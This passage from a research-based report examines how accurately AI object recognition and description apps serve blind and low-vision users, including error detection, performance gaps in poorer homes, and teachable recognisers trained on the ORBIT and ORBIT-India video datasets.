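Many users instead say that an app gives them more control. Karen Morad, a blind 16-year-old from Cairo, told Reuters that ScribeMe's running commentary on a Kenyan safari made her feel she "could truly see". Her brother developed the app, so she is not a neutral source. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 106 people with impaired vision. It found that 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it, while 9% declined, partly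 because they doubted its accuracy. The participants came from an online research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

The comparison with a white cane also leaves out the usual alternative to an app, which is help from another person. Someone who can't read a receipt has to trust somebody else to read it. *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (Gesu India, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian man who had been cheated in financial transactions and now used an app to check his groceries and receipts, so he relied less on shopkeepers.

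Privacy can lead users to prefer either an AI tool or a human reader. In *The AI Quagmire*, a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) asked users of AI descriptions how they would want sensitive information read. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% of blind and low-vision users preferred it to a human reader, but only 16% did if it shared the images with a technology company. This supports Bennett and Keyes's view that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, since users' preferences depended on who else would get the images.

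Users don't always want independence, either. Five of the seven people in the Indian study felt self-conscious about using an app around sighted friends and family, and some feared seeming "too independent". The man who checked his receipts didn't do so at a family friend's shop, because it would have felt like a breach of trust.

Whether judgement really passes to the device depends largely on how well users can tell when it is wrong.

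### Mistakes that users describe

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023. All but one were totally blind, all used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI. Some had run into trouble with things from outside mainstream American culture:

- One participant's shirt showed an Apsara, a figure from Cambodian dance who wears a crown. Seeing AI described an animal.
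- Another wanted to scan snacks and drinks in a Mexican grocery. It could take six minutes to find the barcode, and then the app sometimes didn't recognise the product.
- Seeing AI could not read an English translation of the Quran printed beside the Arabic. The participant thought that the Arabic text had confused it.
- One participant could read no Korean text with either of two apps, and another found that few apps supported Khmer.

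Only the shirt is a clear case of a system misinterpreting what a picture shows. The Mexican groceries were probably missing from a product database, which better training images would not fix. The other two are failures to read text, which still matter for recognising objects because a tin of tomatoes and a tin of beans may differ only in what is printed on them. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%.

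The interviews show that such errors happen, but not how often, or whether they are more common than errors on American products. The same participants described many mistakes with ordinary American things. One app identified a pack of corn on the cob as a possible ice pop, and Be My AI listed brands that the participant knew the bar didn't sell.

The participants knew the apps could be wrong. They advised beginners not to rely on them, and first tried the apps on things they already knew. To check an answer, they felt the packaging, shook tins, tried a second app or asked someone sighted. One man doubted Be My AI when it reported a vending machine in his staff room, so he asked a colleague and learned that the app was right.

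These methods work best at home. A person who cooks on a clay stove every day doesn't need an app to identify it, so a classifier that fails on that stove in a benchmark may cause its owner no trouble. Participants in India preferred touch and memory in familiar places, and used their apps in unfamiliar ones or when no one was free to help. The income gap probably matters most for objects that feel alike, such as jars and packets, and in other people's homes. No one has tested recognition separately on the objects that blind people need help with in poor homes.

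### How many mistakes users catch

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how well 12 blind and low-vision people detected errors. Each participant was sent 15 grocery items at home, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, three brands of crisps and two flavours of sparkling water. They picked up each item, photographed it with a test app, heard the app's name for it and said whether that name was right. Each participant went through all the items twice, for a total of 30 trials.

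The app had every advantage. Hong and Kacorri had fine-tuned its classifier on 3,375 photographs of these same products, all taken by blind people. It also said "Don't know" when its confidence was low, and the participant then took another picture. Even so, only 76% of the names it gave were right. These are the average results per participant:

| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected it |
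|---|---|---|
| Name was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Name was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

(The four figures add up to 29.5 rather than 30, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, and they did no better the second time. About one in seven of the names they accepted was wrong, but they rejected fewer than 4% of the correct names. These results fit the worry about deference, although accepting an answer is also a sensible default when most answers are right.

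The 49% is a rough figure, as it varied widely between the 12 people, some of whom had enough sight to help them judge. The items were also hard to tell apart by touch, as a can of Coke feels just like a can of Diet Coke. A person holding the Nepalese soap that six systems labelled as food in 2019 would probably have recognised it by its smell. When a system mixes up very different things, the error may therefore be easier to catch than the 49% suggests, at least if the object is within reach.

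The gap in unnoticed errors depends on how often users catch mistakes as well as on the app's accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that an app misnames 10 of 100 objects in richer homes and 30 of 100 in poorer ones. If users everywhere catch half of these errors, 5 go unnoticed in the richer homes and 15 in the poorer ones. If users in poorer homes instead catch two thirds because the mistakes are more obvious, 10 go unnoticed there. Accuracy alone can't show which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured how detection varies with income.

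In everyday use, people may check even less than they did in this test. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about the apps they regularly used, and in nine of the 20 participant-app pairs, the participant never verified the results. One man said of Seeing AI that "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Others didn't check because they thought errors were obvious, but any errors they missed would not have changed that impression.

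The survey by Silverman and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Among people who used AI to describe images, 56.3% of those with disabilities rated the descriptions "mostly accurate", against 46.4% of those without. For AI captions, people with disabilities were less likely than those without to give that rating. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people detect captioning errors more easily than errors in visual descriptions. The two groups may also have used the tools for different tasks.

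In the same survey, 44% of the 1,070 disabled participants used visual description tools, and 91 of these users, roughly one in five, reported harm from a mistake. One person asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was obvious, but a wrong number of daily applications might not have been. The survey covered only the United States and didn't sort these harms by income or type of object.

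### Checking a chatbot's answers

Chatbots now let users check an answer by asking another question. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study, collected 551 entries from blind and low-vision people who used a chatbot-based app. In 375 of them (68.1%), the person asked follow-up questions, sometimes to confirm that an item was present or that they were wearing a mask correctly. Poor image quality or a privacy filter often ended the exchange.

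A follow-up question can bring out a detail that the first answer left out, but it is a weaker check than a second opinion because the same model is usually answering from the same photograph. If a chatbot has mistaken a clay stove for a flowerpot, its next answer may well repeat the mistake in more detail.

Be My AI's instructions, as extracted in 2025, tell it to suggest calling a volunteer whenever it isn't sure of an answer. This is a good safeguard if the model's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors. Hong and Kacorri's test app had a similar rule and still gave the wrong name about a quarter of the time.

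Recent research on Be My AI has looked more at whether its answers are useful than at whether they are correct. *Say It My Way* (2026) examined how 11 blind people tried to control the app's responses, first in five prepared situations and then in at least 25 uses that each person recorded in daily life. Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave long answers instead of the specific detail a user needed. Longer answers also contain more statements to check.

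### A week with seven users in India

The study by Gesu India and colleagues is the closest look at recognition apps in a country where many of the homes in Dollar Street are. Seven blind or low-vision adults used Seeing AI, Lookout or a third app, Supersense, for a week. They chose their own tasks and sent in voice messages and screenshots. They judged 41 of 67 tasks (61%) unsuccessful:

| Kind of task | Attempted | Unsuccessful |
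|---|---|---|
| Finding a particular object | 25 | 20 |
| Identifying an object | 29 | 14 |
| Exploring a scene | 13 | 7 |

The app misrecognised the object in 22 of the failures, gave no feedback in ten, detected nearby things but not the object itself in seven, and gave too vague a description in two.

The 61% does not show how Indian homes affect accuracy, because the study had no comparison group in another country. The objects included laptops, keys, earphones and phone chargers, which look much the same everywhere. Participants devised most of the tasks for the study and made some deliberately difficult, such as finding a chair in a dim room.

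Many of the photographs were also poor, with visible faults in 19 of 33 screenshots from unsuccessful tasks. The object was partly or wholly out of the frame in ten, too close in three, badly lit in three and behind a hand in two, and one picture was blurred. None of the participants reported being aware of these faults. A woman who had failed at all ten of her tasks was surprised to learn that in five of them the object wasn't in the picture at all. But the other 14 screenshots were clear and well lit and showed the whole object, so bad photography can't explain all the failures.

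The evidence on Indian objects comes from the interviews and consists of impressions, though from people with years of experience of the apps. Participants had noticed that the apps did worse on things specific to India, and one wanted them to recognise items in her kitchen better. A long-time Lookout user found it "less useful" in India, although he was pleased that it recognised poha, a dish of flattened rice.

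All seven participants had degrees, professional jobs and stable internet access, and most lived in large or medium-sized cities. Gesu India and colleagues acknowledge that this group was relatively privileged. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about poor homes, where the Dollar Street results suggest that recognition apps would fail more often.

### CLIP on blind users' photographs

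Bad framing and poor light affect blind users everywhere and cause errors in addition to those caused by the objects themselves. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, compared how well 25 versions of CLIP performed on two collections from blind and low-vision people and two from the web, COCO and Open Images. Of the collections from blind and low-vision people, ORBIT consists of videos of users' own belongings, and VizWiz consists of photographs that people submitted to an app with a question.

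The researchers tested CLIP the same way on every collection, having it choose among a fixed number of randomly drawn classes. Accuracy was on average 15.0 percentage points lower on the blind users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for one of the largest versions of CLIP to 22.8 for a small one. Part of the gap may arise because the collections contain different objects, some of which are harder to tell apart than others.

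To separate the causes, Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fault lowers the chance of a right answer when the other faults stay the same. These are the average reductions, in percentage points:

| Fault in the picture | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Unusual angle or rotation | 9 | 8 |
| Something in front of the object | 9 | 14 |
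| Too dark or too bright | 23 | 8 |

CLIP was also less accurate on objects that assist blind people, such as white canes and Braille devices, than on ordinary belongings. In ORBIT's videos of single objects, its accuracy was 41.8% on the assistive objects and 58.9% on the ordinary ones. When the objects appeared among other items in a realistic scene, accuracy was 25.8% and 50.9%. Captions in three large training datasets mentioned the assistive objects about 16 times less often. Larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object but left the gap roughly constant, much as they did for rich and poor homes on Dollar Street.

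CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when the prompt gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"), but blind people often describe objects by how they feel.

Showing CLIP five example images of each object shrank the gap between ordinary and assistive objects from 17.1 points to 2.1 in the simple videos, but only from 25.1 to 14.6 in the realistic scenes.

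Developers can also help people take better pictures. Gesu India and colleagues note that iPhones give spoken feedback on framing, but that this was not yet widely available on the Android phones that dominate in India. This is changing. Guided Vision uses voice feedback to help users reframe an object that isn't aligned with the camera, according to an announcement reproduced on AppleVis, a community website for blind and low-vision people. The American Foundation for the Blind reports that the camera on Google's Pixel phones now uses Gemini to describe the scene more fully while a blind person frames a photograph.

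### Why the two gaps can't be added

When a blind person in a poor home uses a recognition app, the object may be both rare in the training data and badly photographed. Each problem can remove clues that the other would have left, as the mud wall and dim light did in the toothbrush example.

The 15.0-point gap for blind users' photographs cannot meaningfully be added to the 25.7-point income gap that Gustafson and colleagues found for CLIP. The two studies used different photographs, classes and versions of CLIP, and one counted only the model's first guess while the other allowed five.

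The two gaps also overlap. Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP's errors on pictures from poor homes were associated with dark lighting and objects blocking the view, which are two of the faults in Massiceti and colleagues' table. Adding the gaps together would therefore count some dark pictures twice.

Even with matching tests, the combined effect could be larger or smaller than the sum. Suppose a system is right about 90% of sighted people's photographs from rich homes, 70% of theirs from poor homes, and 75% of blind people's photographs from rich homes. Its accuracy on blind people's photographs from poor homes depends on how the two problems interact:

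| Assumption | Accuracy for blind people in poor homes |
|---|---|
| The losses add up in percentage points (20 + 15) | 55% |
| Each problem divides the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount | 44% |
| Both losses come entirely from dim light, in the same pictures | 70% |

The second row follows the logic of logistic regression, which adds effects on a scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$$

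Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $x_1$ is 1 for a poor home and 0 for a rich one, and $x_2$ is 1 for a blind photographer and 0 for a sighted one. In rich homes the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 for sighted photographers and 3 to 1 for blind ones, a third as high. In poor homes the odds for sighted photographers are 7 to 3. Dividing those by three gives blind photographers odds of 7 to 9, or a 44% chance of a right answer.

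Massiceti and colleagues found that bad photographs mostly did no more harm to recognition of objects that only blind people use, such as white canes and Braille devices, than to recognition of ordinary objects. An obstruction lowered accuracy by 9 points for ordinary objects and 7 for these rarer ones, and only overexposure did more harm to the rarer ones. If unusual household objects behave the same way, the effects of a bad photograph and an unfamiliar object would mostly add up without making each other worse. This is only a hint, because that is a large assumption and the test used CLIP rather than a current assistant.

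### Cultural tests on blind users' own photographs

The closest substitute for the missing measurement sorts photographs by culture instead of income. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) asked 165 people to search VizWiz for pictures related to their cultural background and to improve the captions. The researchers kept the 324 pictures on which at least two people agreed, covering 60 cultures.

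Six models then described the pictures, and 60 people judged the captions for 100 of them, chosen at random. They rated the captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate more than 90% of the time, but found those from two older models inaccurate more than half the time. The better models recognised Japanese mochi, Korean kimchi and lijjat papad, an Indian wafer. They had more trouble with banknotes, and confused those of Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt, a mistake that can cost a blind person money when paying for something.

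This is encouraging about chatbots from 2024 and helps balance the results for CLIP. But many of the pictures showed packaged food and drink, and the better models could read the packaging in several scripts, which wouldn't help them recognise an object without a label, such as a clay stove. A picture's link to a culture also doesn't show where the photographer lived, since a jar of kimchi could be in a kitchen in Chicago. The researchers didn't have the same judges assess a matching set of culturally neutral pictures, so the study measured accuracy on cultural pictures but not how it differed from accuracy on neutral ones.

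The 2025 study by Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues compares how well models with public weights caption cultural pictures and ordinary VizWiz ones. Five models scored within four points on the two sets, but three scored 20 to 26 points lower on the cultural pictures. The scoring was automatic and used CLIP to compare each caption with its picture, so the scores may reflect some of CLIP's own weaknesses. The researchers also read 100 captions from each of two steadier models and found that about a third were correct but generic, missing details such as the name of a symbol or a person.

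Language made a much larger difference. The same researchers translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages and tested models on the same photographs. The model that was most accurate in English fell from 75.6% accuracy in English to 16.9% in the other languages, partly because it often still answered in English. The model that was most accurate in the other languages fell from 61.9% to 44.9%. Since only the language changed, someone who doesn't speak English could get worse answers even from a model that recognised every object equally well.

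None of these tests records household income, and the apps' makers are not known to have published results by income. The accuracy gap between richer and poorer people who use the apps now may be smaller than the gap on Dollar Street, because users need a smartphone and usually an internet connection, which the poorest families in that collection often lack. In that respect they are more like GeoDE's contributors, among whom CLIP's gap between Europe and Africa was about seven points. But GeoDE's contributors could see what they were photographing and sent in clear, well-lit pictures.

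## Can recognition tools be made to fit the homes of their blind users?

With a teachable object recogniser, blind people can add belongings that general systems don't recognise, without waiting for an app's maker to do it. The user films a belan, an Indian rolling pin, a few times and names it, and the phone can then look for it. The tool can't identify something the user has never come across. Microsoft's free Seeing AI app has included such a tool since at least October 2024, according to the company's *Find My Things*. In India, 12 blind and low-vision people have filmed their belongings to help train such tools, but no one appears to have published a test of whether their videos improve recognition.

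### How a phone learns to find a lip balm

An ordinary classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled images to learn a new class. Teachable recognisers use few-shot learning, in which a network already trained on many small sets of examples can learn a new object from five or ten examples. Morrison, Grayson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* how they built Find My Things with help from eight blind or low-vision people aged 14 to 25.

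To teach the app to recognise a lip balm, the user puts it on a clear surface, touches the phone to it and draws the phone slowly back towards the shoulder. The phone vibrates if the lip balm leaves the picture. The user makes four short videos this way, turning the lip balm round and moving it between a table, a chair and the floor so that the app doesn't rely on the background to recognise it.

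The app picks 20 frames from each video. A neural network turns each of the 80 frames into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does, and the app stores the average of the lists, which is called a prototype:

$$c = \frac{1}{80}\sum_{i=1}^{80} f(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a frame and $f(x_i)$ is the network's list for it. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the prototypes were (0.8, 0.2) for the lip balm and (0.2, 0.8) for a wallet. A new picture with the list (0.7, 0.4) would be 0.22 from the lip balm prototype and 0.64 from the wallet prototype, so the lip balm is the better match.

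Teaching is fast because the network itself doesn't change. It took three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro and eight on an iPhone 8. Fine-tuning the network for each user took 18 times as long on a powerful graphics processor and was no more accurate.

To find the lip balm later, the user picks it from a list and sweeps the phone around the room. The app cuts each camera frame into boxes of different sizes and compares them with the prototype. When a box matches closely enough, the app locates the object and guides the user with beeps that get faster and higher as the phone gets nearer. It can do this from up to four metres away.

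### Local names and unfamiliar objects

A teachable recogniser's class list consists of the objects its user has filmed. The user can add a jerrycan, which is missing from the class lists of the large image datasets, in the same way as a mug. The phone only reads the name aloud, so a Hindi word or a misspelling works as well as an English dictionary word. A family that keeps food cool in a clay pot can label it "fridge", because labels aren't checked against a fixed set of correct answers.

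However, the user has to know what the object is, or ask someone, before filming it, so the app can help a woman find her own belan but can't identify an unfamiliar tool in a friend's kitchen.

Find My Things is also weak at telling similar objects apart. Morrison and colleagues encourage people to teach it visually distinct objects, such as keys and a wallet, because early versions confused things like a red and a green marker with very high confidence. Yet they recount that people in the earliest research on teachable recognisers particularly wanted to distinguish things that feel the same, such as bottles of shampoo. The app may be able to distinguish bottles from different brands but not two scents from the same brand. Blind users probably most need accurate recognition for unfamiliar objects and objects that feel alike, but Find My Things can't help with unfamiliar objects and is unreliable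 for some that feel alike.

### ORBIT: videos by blind people

The network behind Find My Things learned from ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings. City, University of London ran the project with funding from Microsoft. In *Disability-first Dataset Creation*, Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) explain that earlier researchers often used pictures taken by sighted people or treated blind people's pictures as outliers. The team chose video over photographs because a moving camera is more likely to catch the object, and the software can discard the frames that miss it. After testing filming techniques with eight people in their homes, they found that starting close to the object and pulling the camera back was easy and framed it well.

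The benchmark version has 3,822 videos of 486 objects. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 77 contributors, and merges those who sent only one object to leave 67 "users". A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 72 contributors, mainly in the UK and Canada. Remote controls, keys, wallets and white canes were among the most common objects. The object is on its own in 2,996 of the videos and among other things in the other 826, as it would be if someone had mislaid it.

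The test mirrors how people would use such a tool. A model is trained on videos from 44 users and then tested on 17 new ones. For each new user, it forms its representations from the videos of single objects, then must identify which of that user's objects is in each frame of the cluttered videos. The new users averaged about nine objects each, so random guessing would be right roughly one time in nine.

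Four standard methods named the right object in 50% to 54% of the cluttered frames, against 65% to 71% when the object was on its own. The highest possible score in the cluttered videos was about 95%, because the object was out of view in the remaining frames. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between users. With one method, it was as low as 25% for some of them.

Results on ORBIT improved quickly. *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (Gu, Chi and colleagues, 2022), which describes the winning entry in a public contest on ORBIT, reports 71.7% on cluttered frames. The prototype method it built on had already risen from 50% to 66%, with a different network and larger images. More than half of the further gain came from adjusting each prototype to account for the user's other objects, which pushes the prototypes further apart. The network in Find My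 Things scored 69.8% on ORBIT. A version of CLIP reached 74.8%, but Morrison and colleagues rejected it because it was far too slow on a phone.

These scores don't measure how often a model mistakes other things for the user's objects. The benchmark shows a model one of the user's own objects and makes it choose among them, whereas a phone's camera sweeping a room mostly picks up things the app was never taught to recognise. An app that beeped at every cup while its owner was looking for a particular mug could still do well on ORBIT. Find My Things uses a confidence threshold to limit such false alarms, and its developers counted them when choosing between models.

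ORBIT also showed that imperfect videos are useful. Morrison and colleagues varied the share of teaching frames that were both blurred and badly framed:

| Share of teaching frames with both faults | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 97.0% |
| 100% | 96.8% |

The set-up was evidently easier than the standard benchmark, so only the differences between rows matter. Keeping the flawed frames probably helps because a blind user's camera will produce the same faults during a search. Throwing out the blurred ones to improve quality would have made the tool worse for the people it was meant for.

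### ORBIT-India

Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues (2026), in *The ORBIT India Dataset*, repeated the exercise in India between July and December 2023. Twelve blind and low-vision people made 587 videos of 76 objects, containing 105,243 images. Each collector was to film ten belongings, making six videos of each one alone and two of it among other things.

More than 90% of Indian smartphone users have Android phones, so the researchers first had to rebuild the iPhone app for Android. The new version reached more people, but the phones' cameras were often worse, and Android did not switch on the flash automatically in the dark. The researchers added a low-light warning, which one man who often forgot to turn on the lights found helpful. Six of the 12 collectors had trouble with overheating or battery drain, and the app sometimes froze after a few videos.

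The researchers also translated the instructions into Hindi, which about 45% of Indians speak, and replaced the examples with Indian ones. Only one of the 12 participants used the app in Hindi. This is weak evidence of how much demand there is for a Hindi version, because the researchers recruited through email lists and WhatsApp groups, and 10 of the 12 had university degrees.

Some of the objects would be hard to find in a British or Canadian home, such as steel drinking glasses, a bangle, hair oil, Indian banknotes and a belan. The belan's owner expected an ordinary app to call it "a stick". Most of the objects are more familiar, such as earphones, chargers, spectacles, phones and wallets, and the 76 objects are of only 36 kinds.

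The surroundings may be more distinctive than the objects. In the Indian videos, some toothbrushes were beside the kitchen sink, which Gesu India and colleagues attribute partly to large families sharing one bathroom. A network that associates toothbrushes with bathroom basins could learn from such videos. But the researchers compared Indian and Western homes using notes about the Indian videos and 100 random images from the original ORBIT, so they can't say how common these differences are.

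The researchers mostly kept the collectors' own labels, including "belan", "trofi" for a trophy and "cain" for a cane. One person labelled a pair of glasses "lamps" because the screen reader made typing difficult, and later asked for the label to be corrected.

### Who did the work, and for how much?

Making the videos safe to publish took much longer than filming them. Gesu India inspected every frame for private details such as faces, certificates and identity cards, and found them in 68 videos. She outlined and blurred each detail by hand, which hid the faces in a family photograph, for example, but left the rest of the room visible. Only one video could not be salvaged. The checking and labelling took her 300 hours, while the 12 collectors spent an average of 3.5 hours each, or about 42 hours in all. At that rate, one person would need around a year of full-time work to check and label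 a collection the size of the original ORBIT.

Private details appeared in 3.8% of the images, well below the roughly 10% in some earlier collections by blind people. The collectors were careful, and one avoided filming keys in case a number was visible. They also disagreed about what was private. One was proud of his trophies and knowingly sent videos of them that showed his full name and his employer's address.

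Collectors who filmed ten objects could choose either 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's finding feature. The work took 3.5 hours on average, so the money comes to about £1.40 an hour, or 6p a video. GeoDE paid $1.08 per photograph, though some of that may have gone to the data company. Three collectors had access to the finding feature. The researchers interviewed two of them, and neither had used it.

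Many collectors didn't finish. Some dropped out because of time pressure and personal circumstances, and the researchers paid them for the objects they had sent. Four collectors contributed one object each and another contributed two. The other seven supplied 70 of the 76 objects, so the dataset mostly reflects their homes.

### What ORBIT-India can't show

Eleven of the 12 collectors lived in India's largest cities, and none lived in a village. Gesu India and colleagues point out that the dataset therefore lacks mud and thatch houses, oil lanterns, charpais and clay utensils, the kinds of object that general systems handle worst. Nine of the collectors were men, and the oldest was 37.

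Five of the families had incomes below 500,000 rupees a year (about $6,000), which is close to the Indian median, and the other seven had more. These bands are too broad to show whether any of the homes would belong to the poorest group on Dollar Street, but it is unlikely because, to take part, collectors needed their own Android phone with 700 megabytes of free storage, about 600 megabytes of mobile data and at least a year's experience with a screen reader.

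Of the 76 objects, 68 have enough videos to train a few-shot model, which needs at least four videos of the object alone and one of it in a realistic scene. The videos show the object more consistently than everyday use would, because the researchers reviewed each submission and asked people to film again if the object was missing for more than half of the video. After this review, the object was completely out of the picture in only 1.1% of the images.

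The paper doesn't test whether training on the Indian videos makes a recogniser more accurate in Indian homes, or whether one trained on the original ORBIT does worse there. The dataset has been public since July 2024, but no later study seems to have tested either question.

### Does more data leave outliers as they were?

ORBIT-India rests on the assumption that adding underrepresented people to a dataset helps them. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, a report for New York University's AI Now Institute. They argue that a system which learns from data builds a model of what is normal and treats everything else as an outlier. More data, on this view, strengthens the model of what is normal and leaves the people outside it even further from the norm.

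Their main example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who tested self-driving car models on footage of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair. All the models would have run her over. The developers said the models were immature and had not yet learned to recognise people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus later tested smarter versions, they would have run her friend over with greater confidence, presumably because they had learned that wheelchairs usually go forwards.

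Whether this would happen in general depends on what the extra data contains. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips of wheelchair users, 10 of whom are travelling backwards. Ten times as much data from the same streets would have 100 such clips in 10,000, which is still 1%, and a model that always predicted forward motion would be right 99% of the time. But adding 100 clips of people travelling backwards to the original dataset would raise their share to 110 in 1,100, or 10%, and training would then penalise a model much more for getting them wrong. It is unclear from the story whether the smarter models' training data included anyone travelling backwards.

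The evidence on household objects supports the same conclusion. More web images hardly helped the poorest homes, as the objection predicts, but fine-tuning on photographs from a wide range of homes helped a great deal. The report's claim that "no amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem" is therefore too strong. It is also hard to reconcile with the report's earlier warning that people missing from the data will be missing from the model.

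Microsoft had helped to organise the workshop behind the report but put much more faith in data. Its *Shrinking the ‘data desert’* presents ORBIT as one of several efforts to fill the gap in data about disabled people.

The objection is stronger for objects that are rare everywhere. When Massiceti and colleagues grouped the ORBIT objects by similarity, more than half of the groups contained a single object. Another thousand contributors would add more keys and remote controls but also new one-off objects, and some users' belongings would always be missing.

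### Personal training as an answer

Personal training avoids much of this problem. The prototype for a user's belan (rolling pin) is the average of only that user's own frames. The belan can be recognised as long as it looks different from the user's other things, even if it looks atypical or has no class.

But the network that turns frames into numbers did learn from other people's belongings, and the data used to train it greatly affects accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues trained the same four methods on older few-shot datasets, which mostly contain clear pictures and simple drawings, and tested them on blind people's videos of single objects. All four were 6 to 28 points less accurate than when they had trained on ORBIT, even though they still had personal examples to learn from.

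This is the best argument for collecting videos in India, but it is indirect. The older datasets differ from ORBIT in picture quality as well as in their objects, and Indian homes may differ from British ones much less than ORBIT differs from a set of drawings.

Later tests of CLIP by Massiceti and colleagues support a similar conclusion, since five examples of each object helped much less in realistic scenes than in simple videos.

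Averaging can also cause problems within one person's data. A folding cane looks different folded and unfolded, and an average of the two might match neither well. Morrison and colleagues found that using more than 20 frames per video lowered accuracy by three to four points, because the user's prototypes became harder to tell apart. This was probably due to noisy frames rather than unusual objects.

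Personal training also moves work from the company to the user. People with uncommon belongings have to film each one, which people with common belongings don't need to do. At three minutes an object, 30 objects take an hour and a half. Microsoft describes teaching as a way to give people agency over the tool, and it does, but this unpaid labour falls most heavily on the people whom the general model serves worst. That is close to the concern that Bennett and Keyes raised about fairness and justice.

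### Asking a volunteer or a chatbot instead

Blind people who want to identify an object can also call a sighted volunteer or send a photograph to a multimodal chatbot. The options have different strengths:

| | Teachable recogniser | Volunteer by video | Multimodal chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object new to the user | no | yes, if the volunteer knows it | often, with some errors |
| User's own belongings | yes, after filming | yes, from a description | sometimes, from a description |
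| Cost | a few minutes per object | no fee for the volunteer's time, plus mobile data | depends on the app, plus mobile data |
| Language | any name, but few languages for instructions | user and volunteer must share one | less accurate outside English in tests |
| Connection | not needed if it runs on the phone | needed throughout | usually needed |
| Who can see the home | nobody else | a stranger | the company that runs the model |

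For an unfamiliar object, the user can only ask a person or a chatbot. A volunteer in another country may not know what a belan is, but can describe a tapered wooden roller, which the user may then recognise. The volunteer can also ask the user to turn the object over or move into the light. Aira offers professional help from trained agents, but Florea and Spînu (2026) note in *VisionAId* that it has a high recurring cost.

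A teachable recogniser is more convenient for finding keys that go missing every morning, since the user doesn't have to call a stranger each time. It can also be more private. Find My Things builds and stores its model on the phone, which could matter a great deal to users who don't want to share sensitive images with a technology company.

However, an "offline" app may still send some pictures off the phone. Florea and Spînu designed VisionAId, a Romanian-language Android app, to run its main functions without a connection. It still sends the clearest frame of each new object to Google's Gemini for a suggested name, and can send pictures of the room when the user wants a description.

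VisionAId cuts the object out of its background before storing it, which should make recognition depend less on the surroundings. But it brings a fixed class list back into the search. If a general detector gives the object a different class from the one it gave during filming, the app demands a closer match. A belan that the detector took for a baseball bat one day and a knife the next would therefore be harder to find than a cup. The paper reports how fast the search runs but not how often it finds the right object, and no blind people have taken part in a formal study of the app. (It also lists Seeing AI as unable to learn personal objects, which has been out of date since 2024.)

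All these tools depend on the user's phone. Florea and Spînu measured speed only on a Samsung Galaxy S21 Ultra, an expensive model, and say that mid-range phones take two to three times as long. The Android version of Find My Things in the Indian project needed software that cheaper phones often lack. A chatbot that runs on a remote server can work on a more basic phone, but every photograph uses mobile data. Gesu India and colleagues cite a price of $19 a month for three gigabytes in South Africa.
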